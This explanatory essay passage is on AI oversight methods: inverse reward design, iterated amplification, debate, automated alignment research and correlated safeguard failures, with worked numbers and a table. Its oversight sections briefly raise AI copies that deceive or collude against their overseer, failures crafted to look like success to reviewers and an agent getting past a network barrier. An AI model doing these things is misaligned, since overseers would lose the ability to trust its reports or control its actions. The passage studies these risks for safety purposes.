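"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who never thinks of lava because there is none where the robot trains. The robot later reaches a place that has some. An ordinary robot would follow the written reward, which doesn't cover lava, and might drive straight through. A robot using the paper's method remains as unsure about lava as it was at the start, because every written reward would have worked equally well in training whether lava was harmless or disastrous.

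The robot also needs a cautious way to act on its doubt. Suppose each metre of ordinary ground loses 1 point, a 10-metre route crosses 2 metres of lava, and a detour takes 14 metres. The direct route scores −10 if lava is like any other ground, but −208 if each metre of lava loses 100 points. A robot that thinks there is a 1% chance that lava is this bad expects an average of about −12 from the direct route and −14 from the detour, so it crosses the lava. It would take the detour if it judged each route by its lowest score under any plausible reward instead of by the average, which is roughly how Hadfield-Menell's team had their robot plan. The drawback is that such a robot will also go round a harmless new carpet.

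The robot avoids the lava although nobody has listed it as a danger or recognised a failure that involves it. Inverse reward design can therefore prevent even unrecognisable failures, as long as they involve something that was missing from training. It does worse with failures involving things that were present in training. If the training house was full of paper scraps and the designer's reward had the robot throw them away, the robot would take this as evidence that paper scraps are worthless, and would throw away the one with the phone number too.

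The method can also go badly wrong when the true reward isn't among the candidates. Suppose the designer wanted to keep the robot off wet ground, and the lawn on the training map happened to be wet. If no candidate mentions wetness, the robot will conclude that it should avoid grass. Its confidence grows from 89% after one such map to 99.8% after three. It will then avoid dry lawns and drive through puddles on the path. The robot's uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because it covers only which candidate is right and assumes that one of them is.

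Designers can add more candidates, and He and Dragan use the remaining uncertainty to choose which situations to show the designer next. But a person or program still has to include wetness among the things that might matter. A robot also has no reason for caution if it can't distinguish lava from red gravel.

### Overseers that improve with the system

Better overseers can recognise failures that others could not. Paul Christiano has long argued that oversight must keep getting better, so that the reward improves alongside the agent. An overseer who can judge the agent at the start of training may be unable to judge it by the end.

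His best-known way to meet the condition is iterated amplification, which Dung and Mai (2026) describe in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. A person divides a hard task into easier ones and gives these to weaker AI systems, and together they can do more than the person alone. Engineers then train the systems to reproduce what the group can do, and the person uses the improved systems on still harder tasks.

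For example, a person might judge a 300-page report by giving one chapter to each of 30 copies of a model, having the copies check every source, and reading their 30 summaries. None of the copies needs to be as capable as the system that wrote the report. If the checks are reliable, the person can then train a model to review whole reports and use copies of it to judge longer work.

Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained this way. People would have to divide an enormous number of tasks, which is expensive, and some tasks may be too complicated for anyone to divide. The copies might also deceive the person or work together against the person's aims. Any fault that survives one round carries over into the next. If each round had a 99% chance of preserving what the person wanted, the chance of preserving it through ten rounds would be about 90%.

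In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute explain why the condition may be hard to meet where it matters most. They consider a plan in which AI agents do the research that shows whether the next generation of AI systems is safe. They argue that the plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work.

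They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding whether an experiment on a small model is evidence about a much larger one. If people reward the conclusions they find convincing, the errors that survive training will be concentrated where reviewers are worst at spotting them, as they were in the experiments with hurried judges.

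Bowkis and colleagues add that an agent's mistakes may differ from a person's. An agent might save a test for deception in a file whose name reveals its purpose to the model under test. Few human researchers would do this, so few reviewers would think to check for it. Agents can also produce far more work than people have time to read.

These are mostly predictions. Bowkis and colleagues say that many errors of current models are fairly easy to catch, and that the models' intentions are often explicit in their output. They also point out that later experiments exposed many mistaken scientific beliefs, such as the 19th-century idea that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and science recovered. They think safety research can rely less on this kind of correction, because the experiment that exposes a mistake may be the release of a dangerous system.

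They see two ways to train agents for tasks that people judge badly. One is generalisation, which means training on similar tasks that people can judge and relying on the skill to carry over. For example, engineers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it will then be good at designing new ones. But they can't measure whether the skill has carried over unless they can judge the harder task, and if they could judge it, they could have trained on it. Quan and colleagues needed the sixth dataset's labels to see that their detector had become worse on it.

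The other way is scalable oversight, which includes iterated amplification and other methods that break a hard judgement into easier ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person may need to judge only the one point that decides the argument. Bowkis and colleagues raise two unsolved problems. Some of the smaller questions will still need judgement, such as how much weight an experiment deserves, and experts may disagree about them. Dividing the task helps only if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole.

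The second problem is combining the separate conclusions into an overall judgment. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. Together they make a very strong case if their errors are unrelated, but they are worth little more than one paper if they all rely on the same theory of how language models behave and that theory is the most likely source of error. A reviewer who checks each paper separately and finds no mistake could still be far too confident in the overall conclusion. Existing oversight methods have no good way to estimate how the errors are connected, and many of the connections have not been noticed.

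Researchers can study both routes on tasks where somebody knows the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can judge and other people can't. Non-experts would judge the answers with the help of some method, and experts would check how often they were right. Since the non-experts couldn't recognise many of the errors on their own, the experiment could measure how many the method helps them recognise. It would not show whether the method also helps when there are no experts to ask.

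### Safeguards that fail together

No single method covers every failure, so developers usually combine several, but how much this helps depends on whether the methods fail independently. Dung and Mai calculate that if ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

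Most combinations of safeguards fall between these extremes. Suppose each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, but there is a 1% chance of a situation that defeats them all at once, such as a failure that looks like success to people. In all other situations, the safeguards fail independently.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 1% shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
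| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

The second safeguard helps a lot in both columns. After the third, further safeguards add little protection unless they work in the situation that defeats the others. Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't reveal the difference between the columns, because each one fails 10% of the time in both.

Dung and Mai examined which of seven conditions could make each of seven AI safety techniques fail. They found that training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having a weaker overseer train a stronger system share almost all their weaknesses. Those three and debate all depend on good work being easier to recognise than to produce, so a failure that people mistake for success could get past all four.

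Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with methods that adjust a model's internal activity, because the two share only one weakness, which is that a system may behave differently outside training. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading system. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They base it on their reading of the literature rather than on experiments, and they count shared weaknesses without estimating how likely each one is.

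A new safeguard is more likely to fail independently if it uses different information. The fourth AI judge added little when a model had learned to satisfy three similar ones, whereas a side camera would have exposed the hovering hand. Some safeguards don't judge behaviour at all. A network barrier, for example, stops an agent from reaching another company's computers whether or not anyone would recognise the attempt as wrong. Barriers also fail, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, but a flaw in a network service has little to do with how convincing the agent's work looks to a person.
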